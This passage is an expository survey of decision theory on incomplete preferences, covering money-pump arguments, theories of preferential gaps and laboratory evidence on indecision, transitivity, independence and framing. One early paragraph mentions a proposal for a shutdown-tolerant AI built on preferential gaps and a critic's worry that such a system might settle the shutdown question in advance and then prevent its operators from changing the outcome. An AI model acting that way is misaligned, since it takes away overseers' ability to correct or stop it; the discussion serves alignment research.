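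A two-member committee shows how such a gain could arise. One of two equally likely proposals will come up. The first gives one member 4 units of utility and takes 2 from the other, and the second does the reverse. If each member has a veto, the committee rejects whatever comes up and both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either proposal, each has an expected gain of (4 − 2)/2 = 1 unit. A person with two utility functions is in the same position if she accepts only changes that are better on both. To get the gain, it seems she must fix a rate of exchange between the functions.

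But she can get the same gain by comparing whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires. She discards the plan of rejecting both proposals because it scores 0 on both functions, while the plan of accepting either proposal scores 1 on both. She still has a gap between accepting either proposal and accepting only the first, which scores 2 and −1. She can pick either plan without any rate of exchange between the functions.

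A related worry is that the rule will gradually make her act as if she had a complete ranking. In a passage written with Eric Chen, Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. When an agent comes across options it had not foreseen, the rule may force some choices between options it cannot rank, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

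Wentworth replied in a comment on the post that this only makes the agent complete its preferences earlier, at the start, because once it has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI system that does not resist when people press its shutdown button. Wentworth fears that such a system would decide at the start whether the button should be pressed, and then prevent its operators from changing the outcome.

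This objection is serious for an engineer, who needs to know what the machine will do, but much less so for a person accused of irrationality. She may choose arbitrarily between options and stick to her choice, even if she had not ranked one above the other beforehand.

### Preferences that could be completed

If rationality does not require complete preferences, it may still require something weaker. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a standard called coherent extendibility. A person need not rank every pair of options, but it must be possible to fill in the missing rankings without contradicting the ones she has. Similarly, a person can be rational without having an opinion on every question, as long as the opinions she has are consistent.

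Someone who prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either meets this standard, because B could go at the top, at the bottom or in between without contradicting her one preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but finds C exactly as good as A, fails it, because every ranking of the three options contradicts at least one of those judgments.

The exact condition is that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they meet this condition, known as strong acyclicity. It is weaker than transitivity. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no ranking of A and C, violates transitivity but not strong acyclicity, and she could fix the violation by ranking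 A above C. Strongly acyclic preferences that are complete are also transitive. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, trades can never force a person with strongly acyclic preferences to accept a sure loss, even if she does not look ahead.

For lotteries, the completed ranking also has to satisfy independence and continuity, so there must be a utility function that fits every preference she has. Such a function always exists if her preferences come from a finite set of utility functions, because any average that gives some weight to each of them will fit. In the job example, equal weights give A+ a score of 7, B 6.5, A 6 and C 5.5. If the function that favours free time gets three quarters of the weight, B comes first with 7.75, followed by C, A+ and A. Both rankings put A+ above A, as she does.

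This standard also applies to Hare's case, in which an agent chooses between two gambles with the same odds, one of which offers better prizes. Every expected-utility ranking that respects her preferences over the prizes places that gamble higher, so she could complete her preferences only by preferring it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also argues, on different grounds, that rationality requires her to prefer it.

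However, even a person with no preferences at all would meet this standard, because she has none for a completed ranking to contradict. The standard also does not determine which of the possible rankings she should adopt, or whether anyone else, such as a designer, should complete her preferences for her.

### What is a gap?

Both sides of the money pump debate assume that the person's preferences have a gap, but philosophers disagree about what a gap means. The answer matters to anyone who has to act for somebody else. For example, a patient's brother might have to choose between two treatments that she cannot rank, one offering more years of life and the other better health.

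Perhaps she has a ranking and does not know it. People who face hard choices make lists, ask friends and sleep on the decision, which makes most sense if they have a preference to discover. They also misjudge their own tastes, as when someone moves away from a city and is surprised by how much they miss it. Blume and colleagues note that a set of utility functions can represent someone's lack of confidence in their tastes, perhaps because they have not had time to think them through. Extreme cases offer another reason to think the patient has a ranking. If the second treatment offered only one year, she would choose the first, and if it offered 30, she would choose the second. It is natural to suppose that her preference switches at some number in between, even if she can't name it.

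If this account is right, her brother should look for the answer. He can ask her more questions, remind her of earlier decisions or introduce her to people who have had each treatment. He should keep both options open while he looks. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* notes that some economic models also treat incompleteness as temporary, so people keep their options open in the meantime. The article adds that leaving a preference unsettled can itself be unpleasant, so a long search can be unpleasant for her too.

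It is hard to explain what the hidden ranking consists of. Gustafsson thinks a preference is a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. If so, a patient who has carefully compared the treatments and ranked neither higher has no such disposition left to discover. The account is more plausible as a claim about which treatment is better for her, since people can be wrong about that.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argued that vagueness explains these cases. Suppose the number of years from the second treatment rises one day at a time. The first treatment is better at the low end, the second is better at the high end, and neither seems better in a range between them. If it were false, rather than vague, throughout that range that either treatment is better, the range would need a border. A sharp border is hard to believe, because a single day would then make the difference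 between "better" and "not better". Broome argued that a blurred border is impossible too. At the lower border, it would be unsettled whether the first treatment is better but false that the second is. He thought this asymmetry is enough to make the first treatment better, which would settle the question. He concluded that "better" is vague throughout the range.

One theory of vagueness treats a vague word as having many acceptable precise meanings. Each precise meaning of "better" gives a complete ranking, much like one function in a multi-utility representation. It is then true that one treatment is better or the two are equal, because this holds on every precise meaning, but no particular ranking is true. Completeness therefore holds, but in a form that doesn't help the brother. Wang notes that the link between vagueness and gaps depends partly on which theory of vagueness is right. If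 vagueness is a kind of ignorance, this account becomes a version of the previous one.

If Broome is right and vagueness is not ignorance, the brother has no hidden fact to find. He has to draw a line, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at 18. He may draw it anywhere among the unclear cases, as long as he respects the clear cases on either side and does not claim to have discovered what she really wanted. This seems right for minor choices but less so for grave ones, which people agonise over in a way they don't over whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald. Wang remarks that tossing a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems unfitting in a case like that of Sartre's student.

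The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her best-known argument, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a terrible painter, clearly less creative than Mozart, who improves in small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small improvement cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But if neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not seem more creative than Mozart either, they are not equal, and the remaining possibility is that they are on a par.

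The argument has the same weakness as the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Small improvements may likewise add up to a change that no single step seems to produce, as the vagueness account would predict. Even if the argument succeeds, parity would violate the completeness axiom, because it would be a fourth relation and the axiom permits only three.

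Parity better explains why hard choices feel personal. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. Wang doubts some of what Chang infers about AI from her theory, but agrees that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. The patient might decide that she is someone who wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and choose the longer life for that reason. Her brother cannot discover this decision in advance, because she has not made it. If she can decide, he should give her time and help her think. If she can't, he has to accept that neither treatment is the one she would have wanted, and choose a reasonable one.

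In practice, he may learn something from how her answers vary. If she has a hidden ranking, careful deliberation on different days should tend to lead her to the same treatment. If the treatments are on a par, or "better" is vague, her conclusions may change from day to day without her making a mistake. So if her answers keep changing while the facts and her health stay the same, he has some reason to stop searching for a hidden ranking.

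## Can people rank any two options?

An ordinary choice can hide a preferential gap, a problem Danan takes up in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005). Economists who want to detect gaps therefore give their subjects other options, for example to postpone the choice, decline to answer or leave it to chance. People can take these options for reasons other than a preferential gap, and experimenters put much of their effort into ruling those reasons out.

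### Paying to postpone

Psychologists tell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went into a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. Someone who wants an encyclopedia and can rank the two has no reason to leave without one.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer based an experiment on this idea in *Are preferences incomplete?*. Subjects chose among menus of lotteries and could take a menu with several options, leaving the final choice for later. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) report in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that these subjects postponed choices between lotteries and sure sums to a later session even when this cost them a little money. Two thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl object that this reading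 assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility. A person with a complete ranking today might also pay to wait if she expects her tastes to change or hopes to learn something in the meantime.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) addressed the second of these possibilities by running two versions of an experiment at the University of St Andrews. Subjects chose from 26 menus built from five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. For example, one headset was wireless but from a little-known brand, while some others were basic models from famous brands. One version followed the usual practice and forced subjects to choose from every menu. The other let them answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one subject in four won the headset.

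In the earlier version, postponing cost a winner £1, and subjects could try on the headsets before the final choice, so some may have paid to learn more about them. In the later version, they learned nothing new by waiting. Postponing cost 50 pence and switching from one headset to another cost £6, both out of an initial £8, so a subject with a clear favourite did best by naming it at once. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 per cent of subjects chose to postpone.

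The subjects who were free to postpone were generally more consistent when they did choose. For most of those who sometimes postponed, utility maximisation described their behaviour less well than a model in which a person chooses if one option is at least as good as all the others and otherwise waits.

The gain in consistency is only weak evidence that people lack a complete ranking. People who skip the hardest menus avoid the choices where they are most likely to make mistakes, so they would look more consistent even if they had a complete ranking and sometimes misjudged close options. A personality questionnaire provides more support. Subjects who postponed scored higher on indecisiveness than those who never did, and among the subjects who had to choose, the indecisive ones were more likely to contradict themselves. Some evidence also suggests that this group became more consistent during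 the experiment, without any new information. Some of them may have started without a ranking and formed one by thinking about the headsets.

### Two urns

Cettolin and Riedl removed the delay. Their subjects worked through a table of 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. A draw of the subject's chosen colour paid 15 euros. Urn A's composition was known and changed by five balls per row, from all red to all black. A colleague who had no other part in the experiment had filled Urn B as he liked and sealed it. In every row, subjects could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

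Suppose a subject treats Urn B as if it held 50 winning balls. She prefers Urn A when it has 55 and Urn B when Urn A has 45, so she is indifferent in only one row. A subject who dislikes the unknown urn may treat it as if it held 40 winning balls, but she is also indifferent in only one row. Any theory that reduces the unknown urn to a single number predicts this. But if a subject can say only that Urn B has between 33 and 67 winning balls, she cannot rank the urns in the seven rows from 35 to 65.

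About half the subjects ticked the middle option more than once. Cettolin and Riedl tested several other explanations:

- The subjects may barely notice the difference between, say, a 45 and a 50 per cent chance. The experimenters measured each subject's sensitivity to odds with 33 further lotteries and found that most of the repeated ticking could not come from this.
- They may tick the box out of carelessness, or treat any two fairly close options as equal. But in a second experiment, with a safe payment in place of the unknown urn, hardly anybody ticked it more than once.
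- The pattern may depend on the particular prize. In a third experiment the unknown urn paid more, and many subjects still ticked the box repeatedly, in rows that largely matched the predictions of a model with gaps.

A taste for mixing is harder to rule out. Someone who dislikes the unknown urn may find a coin toss between the two urns less worrying than Urn B alone. She could then rank every option and still prefer the coin toss in several rows. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), again finds that about half the subjects behave as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts. Cettolin and Riedl also measured what subjects would pay for the coin toss, on the assumption that someone who prefers it would pay something. They concluded that some subjects randomised because they could not rank the urns and others because they liked randomising.

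### Declining to rank a gamble

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted subjects to be able to answer "I don't know" without triggering a coin toss. They recruited more than 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main experiment. The gambles' payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid 2 dollars for a verb and 14 dollars for anything else, and another paid 11 dollars for a verb and 9 dollars for anything else. Subjects compared each of these two with a list of 25 gambles, and went through all 50 comparisons twice. On one pass they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know. On the other pass they had to pick one of the two gambles.

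On the pass with four answers, an algorithm used each subject's answers to predict what they would choose in a question they never saw. The experimenters based any bonus on that prediction instead of giving subjects the gambles they had picked. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to state clear preferences and to answer "I don't know" rather than guess when they had none.

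In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects said at least once that they didn't know. Those subjects gave that answer an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and it made up about 3 per cent of all answers. The most undecided subject left 17 comparisons unranked.

These subjects seem to have distinguished gaps from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. In other comparisons, they tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. Their other answers mostly fitted the theory as well. For instance, someone who cannot rank a gamble against the 14-dollar one should not prefer the 14-dollar one to a version of that gamble that pays more in both cases. Roughly 80 per cent of the relevant answers met conditions like this.

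Nielsen and Rigotti also investigated what caused the gaps. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent left at least one pair unranked, as did 36 per cent of those who were sure. One subject put the chance at exactly 40 per cent and still could not rank 14 pairs. When the experimenters replaced the dictionary with cards and stated odds, the share was almost the same, at 37 per cent. They conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from unsettled attitudes to risk and little from unsettled beliefs. This is somewhat at odds with Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment, where hardly anyone repeatedly hesitated between a gamble with known odds and a sure sum of money. But both results suggest that such gaps are narrow when the odds are known.

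In a further treatment with 200 new subjects, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs behind symbols and wrote others as long arithmetic expressions. This time 76 per cent of subjects said at least once that they didn't know, and about half declined to rank the pairs with the arithmetic. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people trust the "I don't know" answer and use it when they should, which seems right. The treatment gives weaker support to their suggestion that 39 per cent is a lower bound for more complicated decisions, because someone who declines to work out a sum may still have a clear ranking of the amounts.

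Forcing subjects to choose made them less coherent. On the forced pass, 4.0 per cent of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of subjects' strict preferences when they were not forced to choose. The second figure rises to 3.3 per cent if violations involving reported indifference are included. In 29 per cent of the forced violations, the subject had elsewhere called at least one pair of the options equal or unrankable.

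The paper's highest estimates of incompleteness, which count reversed choices, should be treated with more caution. When subjects had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble on the forced pass 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, reasoning that a person who reverses her choice may have had no ranking without realising it. By this measure, 95 per cent of subjects had gaps in their preferences, and adding those who said outright that they didn't know brings the total to 98 per cent.

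However, a subject with a complete ranking who makes a mistake in one comparison out of 15 has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate hidden gaps in people's rankings from random variation in choice. Their best evidence for gaps is that people reversed most often on the same questions that other people declined to answer, with a correlation of about 0.8. But mistakes are also more common when two gambles are close in value, and others may hesitate over the same questions. The reversals show that some comparisons are harder than others, but not whether the people who reversed had a complete ranking.

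Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that economists get cleaner data when they let people say they don't know, but that gaps in people's preferences over simple gambles are uncommon enough for forced choices to approximate their tastes fairly well.

### Betting on shapes

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this method is not incentive compatible, meaning that subjects might earn more by answering dishonestly. Subjects knew little about the algorithm and might have tried to outwit it. They also could not teach it that they would rather toss a coin than take either gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti concede the theoretical point but reply that people seem to have answered honestly, since under ordinary incentives subjects repeated 86 per cent of the strict preferences they had given to the algorithm.

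Halevy and colleagues tested for incomplete preferences without relying on people to admit indecision. They worked out which answers people with complete preferences could give, then counted the answers outside that range. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Everybody prefers 30 dollars to nothing, so any gap in the students' preferences has to come from their beliefs about which shape is larger.

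In each round, a subject answered three questions. In two of them, she valued a bet on the left shape and a bet on the right shape by stating what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be worth as much as each bet. She could give a single number or an interval, such as 45 to 55 per cent. The computer then drew a lottery at random. If its chance of winning was above her interval, she received the lottery, and if it was below, she kept the bet. If it fell inside, a fair coin decided which she got. In the third question, she could bet on left or right, or mix the two bets in any proportion by filling an urn with 100 balls marked L or R.

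If someone simply thinks the right shape is 70 per cent likely to be larger, they answer 70 for right and 30 for left, and bet everything on right. People who dislike uncertainty may prefer a mixture of the two bets, which protects them against being wrong. Halevy and colleagues therefore allowed for a very broad class of preferences, which they call convex. With convex preferences, if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Even convex preferences rule out some answers if they are complete. Suppose a subject reports 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes.

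1. For a lottery with a 55 per cent chance, she has asked for a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on left. If her preferences are complete, she must find that toss at least as good as the lottery.
2. She has asked for the same with the bet on right, so she must find that toss at least as good too.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of the two tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. In that mixture, half the chance goes to the lottery and half to the two bets in equal parts. One of the bets is sure to win, so together they are worth exactly 50 per cent. The mixture wins with a chance of 52.5 per cent, whichever shape is larger.

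She would have to find a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, which nobody does. For a person with gaps in her preferences, the argument fails at its first step. She asked for the coin toss because she could not rank the bet against the lottery, and her request does not show that she liked the toss at least as well as either one.

In 53 per cent of rounds, subjects answered as standard expected utility predicts. They were either certain which shape was larger or, in 21 per cent of all rounds, valued both bets at exactly 50. In 41 per cent of rounds they gave at least one interval, and 43 per cent of those rounds were incompatible with complete, convex preferences. Of the subjects, 73 per cent gave incompatible answers in at least one round and 42 per cent in three or more. Only 12 per cent fitted standard expected utility in every round.

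Confusion probably explains some of this. Among subjects who correctly answered the three rounds with obvious answers, the rates were lower but still high, with 62 per cent violating the model in at least one of the other nine rounds and 30 per cent in three or more. Subjects who violated the model also took slightly longer to answer, a median of about 40 seconds against 35, so they were not rushing.

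Subjects mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. In about 32 per cent of those cases they valued both bets at 50, so indifference explains the mixing. Another 38 per cent fit convex preferences, and the remaining 30 per cent fit neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues regard that 30 per cent as a conservative estimate of the mixing caused by gaps in people's preferences, because people with gaps in their preferences can also give answers that look complete.

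Two rounds show the difference between gaps and indifference especially well. One showed a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles with nearly the same areas. Subjects were about equally good at finding the larger shape, at 58 per cent for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But you can compare squares by looking at one side, while comparing rectangles requires weighing height against width. With the squares, half the subjects valued both bets at exactly 50 and 32 per cent gave an interval. With the rectangles, only 18 per cent said 50 for both and 54 per cent gave an interval, a difference that the accuracy of their bets would not have revealed.

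The test shows only that completeness, convexity and a weak form of transitivity do not all hold, so completeness may not be the assumption that fails. Most violations also came from a mismatch between the intervals and the mixing. A subject might choose a bet on the right shape over any lottery with a chance below 60 per cent, and then put only 70 of her 100 balls on it. She may be undecided, or she may have made the common mistake of matching her bets to the odds. Halevy and colleagues argue that dropping completeness is the simplest repair, since Bewley's model of imprecise beliefs keeps the other standard axioms and fits the average interval well.

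Why people mix options is still in dispute. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* compares three explanations: people may like mixtures (convex preferences), have strict preferences with some noise, or be uncertain what they prefer. In an experiment registered in 2025, fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted convex preferences, while about 75 per cent fitted noisy choice. If this holds in general, it rules out a liking for mixtures as the main explanation of mixing that is consistent with a complete ranking. But the noise explanation does not require gaps in the ranking either.

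### Indifference and practice

Letting people choose more than one option is another way to separate indifference from indecision. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 subjects 50 menus of gift-card pairs worth £20 each and let them tick as many pairs as they liked. Someone who ticked every pair on a menu received one of them at random, so ticking a pair she liked less was risky. The choices of 100 subjects came reasonably close to utility maximisation, and 83 per cent of these subjects were indifferent between at least two pairs. Many apparent contradictions in forced-choice data may therefore come from people who are happy with either option and pick differently on different occasions.

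Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, adds a treatment in which subjects could also avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. Subjects who liked two options equally could tick both, and those who could not rank them could choose neither. Utility maximisation best explained the decisions of 33 per cent of subjects, and models of incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 per cent. In the second group, indifference and indecision often differed in the way the theory predicts. The other 45 per cent or so did not fit any of these models well, so rejecting completeness does not by itself accurately describe most people.

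Bouacida's results give less support to the idea that people's preferences have gaps. According to Gerasimou, Bouacida's subjects chose among paid tasks and earned a little extra for every additional task they selected. Bouacida finds that indifference is widespread and that allowing for incomplete preferences explains no more of the choices than the classical model does. A complete ranking explains 96 per cent of the choices if they can also depend on which other options are available. The bonus may have hidden some gaps, since it gives subjects who cannot rank two tasks a reason to select both, just as it does subjects who are indifferent between them.

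People also become more consistent with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 subjects in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without any feedback. Subjects could avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5 per cent chose as if they had a complete, transitive ranking, and 40 per cent as if they were maximising expected utility. Both figures had nearly doubled since the first round. About a quarter of subjects had a consistent ranking across all 75 decisions.

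This improvement suggests that many early contradictions are errors that people later correct, or come from tastes that they are still settling. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), tests whether people were learning or had been indifferent all along. Neither account obviously explains the postponed choices, which were infrequent from the start and stayed about as common over the five rounds, even as practice reduced inconsistency. People postponed mainly on menus with complicated lotteries or without a clearly better option.

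### From gambles to harder choices

Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences vary widely with the method. In experiments from the 1980s by Cohen and colleagues, which Nielsen and Rigotti survey, about 10 per cent of subjects displayed indecision, and the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". Cubitt and colleagues let subjects mark any row of a price list as unsure, as long as they also gave a best guess, and 87 per cent marked at least one. Agranov and Ortoleva found that between 50 and 75 per cent of subjects randomised over a range of prices in a way consistent with imprecise preferences. People seem more willing to admit doubt when doing so has no consequences for them, and some of those who randomise do it because they enjoy it.

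The share of pairs that people cannot rank is more informative than the share of people who fail to rank at least one pair. For simple gambles with stated or easily guessed odds, the share of pairs is probably a few per cent. Nielsen and Rigotti picked many of their gambles to fall where they expected gaps, so easy questions alone don't explain their low figure of 3 per cent. Gaps are much more common when the odds are unknown or hard to judge, as the results with urns and shapes show. Perhaps a third of people behave as if they could rank any two money gambles.

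Money gambles are a favourable case for completeness, because everyone agrees that more money is better and the options differ in only two or three numbers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and assertive incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. The urn and shape experiments mostly measure the tentative kind. Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to war, faced the assertive kind, and a laboratory can't give its subjects that choice with real consequences.

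Some evidence suggests that people are undecided about moral questions too, but it is mainly self-reported. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on interviews, and on earlier studies in which participants volunteered that they felt undecided or conflicted, to argue that people experience indecision when they compare two cases, such as two patients who need the same donated kidney, and can report it. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a choice with money at stake, because a respondent who has a ranking may still say she is torn if the question is painful or she does not want to seem callous.

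We also don't know what people do when they are undecided but have to answer. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) proposes that they either think again until they lean one way or pick at random. Suppose that a respondent who is allowed to say she can't decide does so 60 per cent of the time, and names the first patient 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. If she has to choose and always thinks again when undecided, she will name the first patient 75 per cent of the time. If she always picks at random when undecided, she will name the first patient 60 per cent of the time. Either way, her forced answers look like a moderate preference for the first patient, although she was undecided more than half the time.

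The laboratory results give some reason to expect more gaps in people's preferences over careers, medical treatments and moral dilemmas than over gambles. Subjects hesitated more over gambles with very different payoffs than over similar ones, and more over rectangles than over squares. Careers, treatments and dilemmas differ in many more ways than two rectangles do. But this is an extrapolation from small stakes, and people think much longer about a career than about a headset, which gives them time to form a preference they did not have at first.

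## Are the preferences people express consistent?

Even if a person can rank any two options, her rankings may be inconsistent. For a utility function to represent her preferences, she must prefer A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C. Her choice between two lotteries must not depend on a prize that both offer at the same odds, and her answer must not depend on the wording of the question. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have reported violations of all three requirements, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

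### Transitivity

The best-known evidence of intransitive preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969). He used five gambles, the first offering a 7 in 24 chance of winning 5 dollars and the last an 11 in 24 chance of winning 4 dollars. Each gamble had a 1/24 higher chance of winning than the one before it and a prize 25 cents smaller. Tversky showed the chances as sections of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to see, so he expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by prize alone. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is obvious, and there he expected people to choose the better chance. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the next one, but prefers the last to the first.

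Tversky screened 18 volunteers for cyclic preferences, such as preferring gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A. He kept eight who seemed prone to them and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so he counted a gamble as preferred if a subject picked it more than half the time. By this measure, several subjects had cyclic preferences.

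Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if she never has a cyclic preference. They imagine a student who offers his adviser two of three meeting places at a time. She always picks the one nearer to her classroom, which changes with the day:

- Monday: the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the café.
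- Wednesday: the library is nearest, then the café, then the alumni centre.
- Friday: the café is nearest, then the alumni centre, then the library.

Over many weeks, a person could pick the alumni centre over the library, the library over the café, and the café over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, and still have a transitive ranking on any given day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that lets a person's ranking change between answers, as long as each ranking is transitive. Suppose she picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C 90 per cent of the time. She must then rank A above B and B above C at least 80 per cent of the time, so she must pick A over C at least that often. If she does so only 70 per cent of the time, transitive rankings cannot explain her choices. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability that she picks x over y, then:

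P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Only one of Tversky's eight subjects violated this condition by more than chance could easily explain. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students made the same kind of repeated choices from three sets of gambles. One student significantly violated the condition in both sets with money prizes, and nobody did in the third set, which had prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research has cast doubt on his result. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to repeat his study did not reproduce the pattern.

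So there is little evidence that people have cyclic preferences, but this doesn't show that they have one stable ranking. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice also passes the test, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. The adviser passes too, though she has three different rankings, and a single utility function over meeting places would often predict her choices incorrectly.

### Independence

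The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. A draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize, in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because D's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower, at 10 per cent instead of 11 per cent.

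No utility function fits both choices. If a person prefers A to B, then u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she prefers D to C, then 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives the opposite:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The table shows why. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. Independence requires her to ignore those tickets, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven.

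A set of utility functions cannot represent these preferences either, because on every function A's advantage over B equals C's advantage over D. A person with a preferential gap in the first choice therefore has one in the second. If she has to choose, she might pick A and D, but she might just as well pick B and C. In practice the choices are too lopsided to come from people choosing at random when they have a preferential gap. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky (1979) with smaller, hypothetical sums, 82 per cent of subjects took the safe option in the first choice and 83 per cent took the larger prize in the second.

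Random errors can produce a similar pattern in a related problem. Suppose someone slightly prefers a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives her a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The difference in expected utility is then a quarter as large, so errors of the same size will reverse this choice more often than the first. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to value such options and found no systematic violation of independence, although the same people showed the usual pattern when choosing between them. This explanation is harder to apply to Allais's own problem, where the two differences in expected utility are equal.

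### Wording and method

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory defines preferences over outcomes and probabilities, not over descriptions of them, so it assumes that wording is irrelevant without listing this as an axiom.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested this assumption by asking people to choose between two programmes to fight a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group saw the same programmes described as 400 people dying for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. In that group, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, though it was about half as large.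 *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), places such framing effects within his wider study of preferences that come to mind quickly and without much reflection.

The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In a typical pair, one bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The other gives a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. Many people choose the first bet but demand a higher price to sell the second. If the prices show what the bets are worth to them, they chose the less valuable one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. One explanation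 is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

Similar reversals occur without gambles. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with a procedure called matching. According to Cailloux and Destercke, one problem in that study offered a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for 750,000 dollars a year or a partial clean-up for 250,000. When 104 people chose between the two, 48 per cent picked the complete clean-up.

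Another 170 people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Suppose a woman answers that the two would be equally good if the partial clean-up cost 400,000 dollars. The partial clean-up actually costs only 250,000, so she should prefer it. Judged by the figures people filled in, only 12 per cent favoured the complete clean-up.

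People seem to give the more important attribute, here a clean beach, more weight when they choose than when they match. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports the same difference between choosing and stating a value in money, with ratings on a scale falling in between. An official deciding about the beach would need a reason beyond the answers themselves to trust one method over the other.

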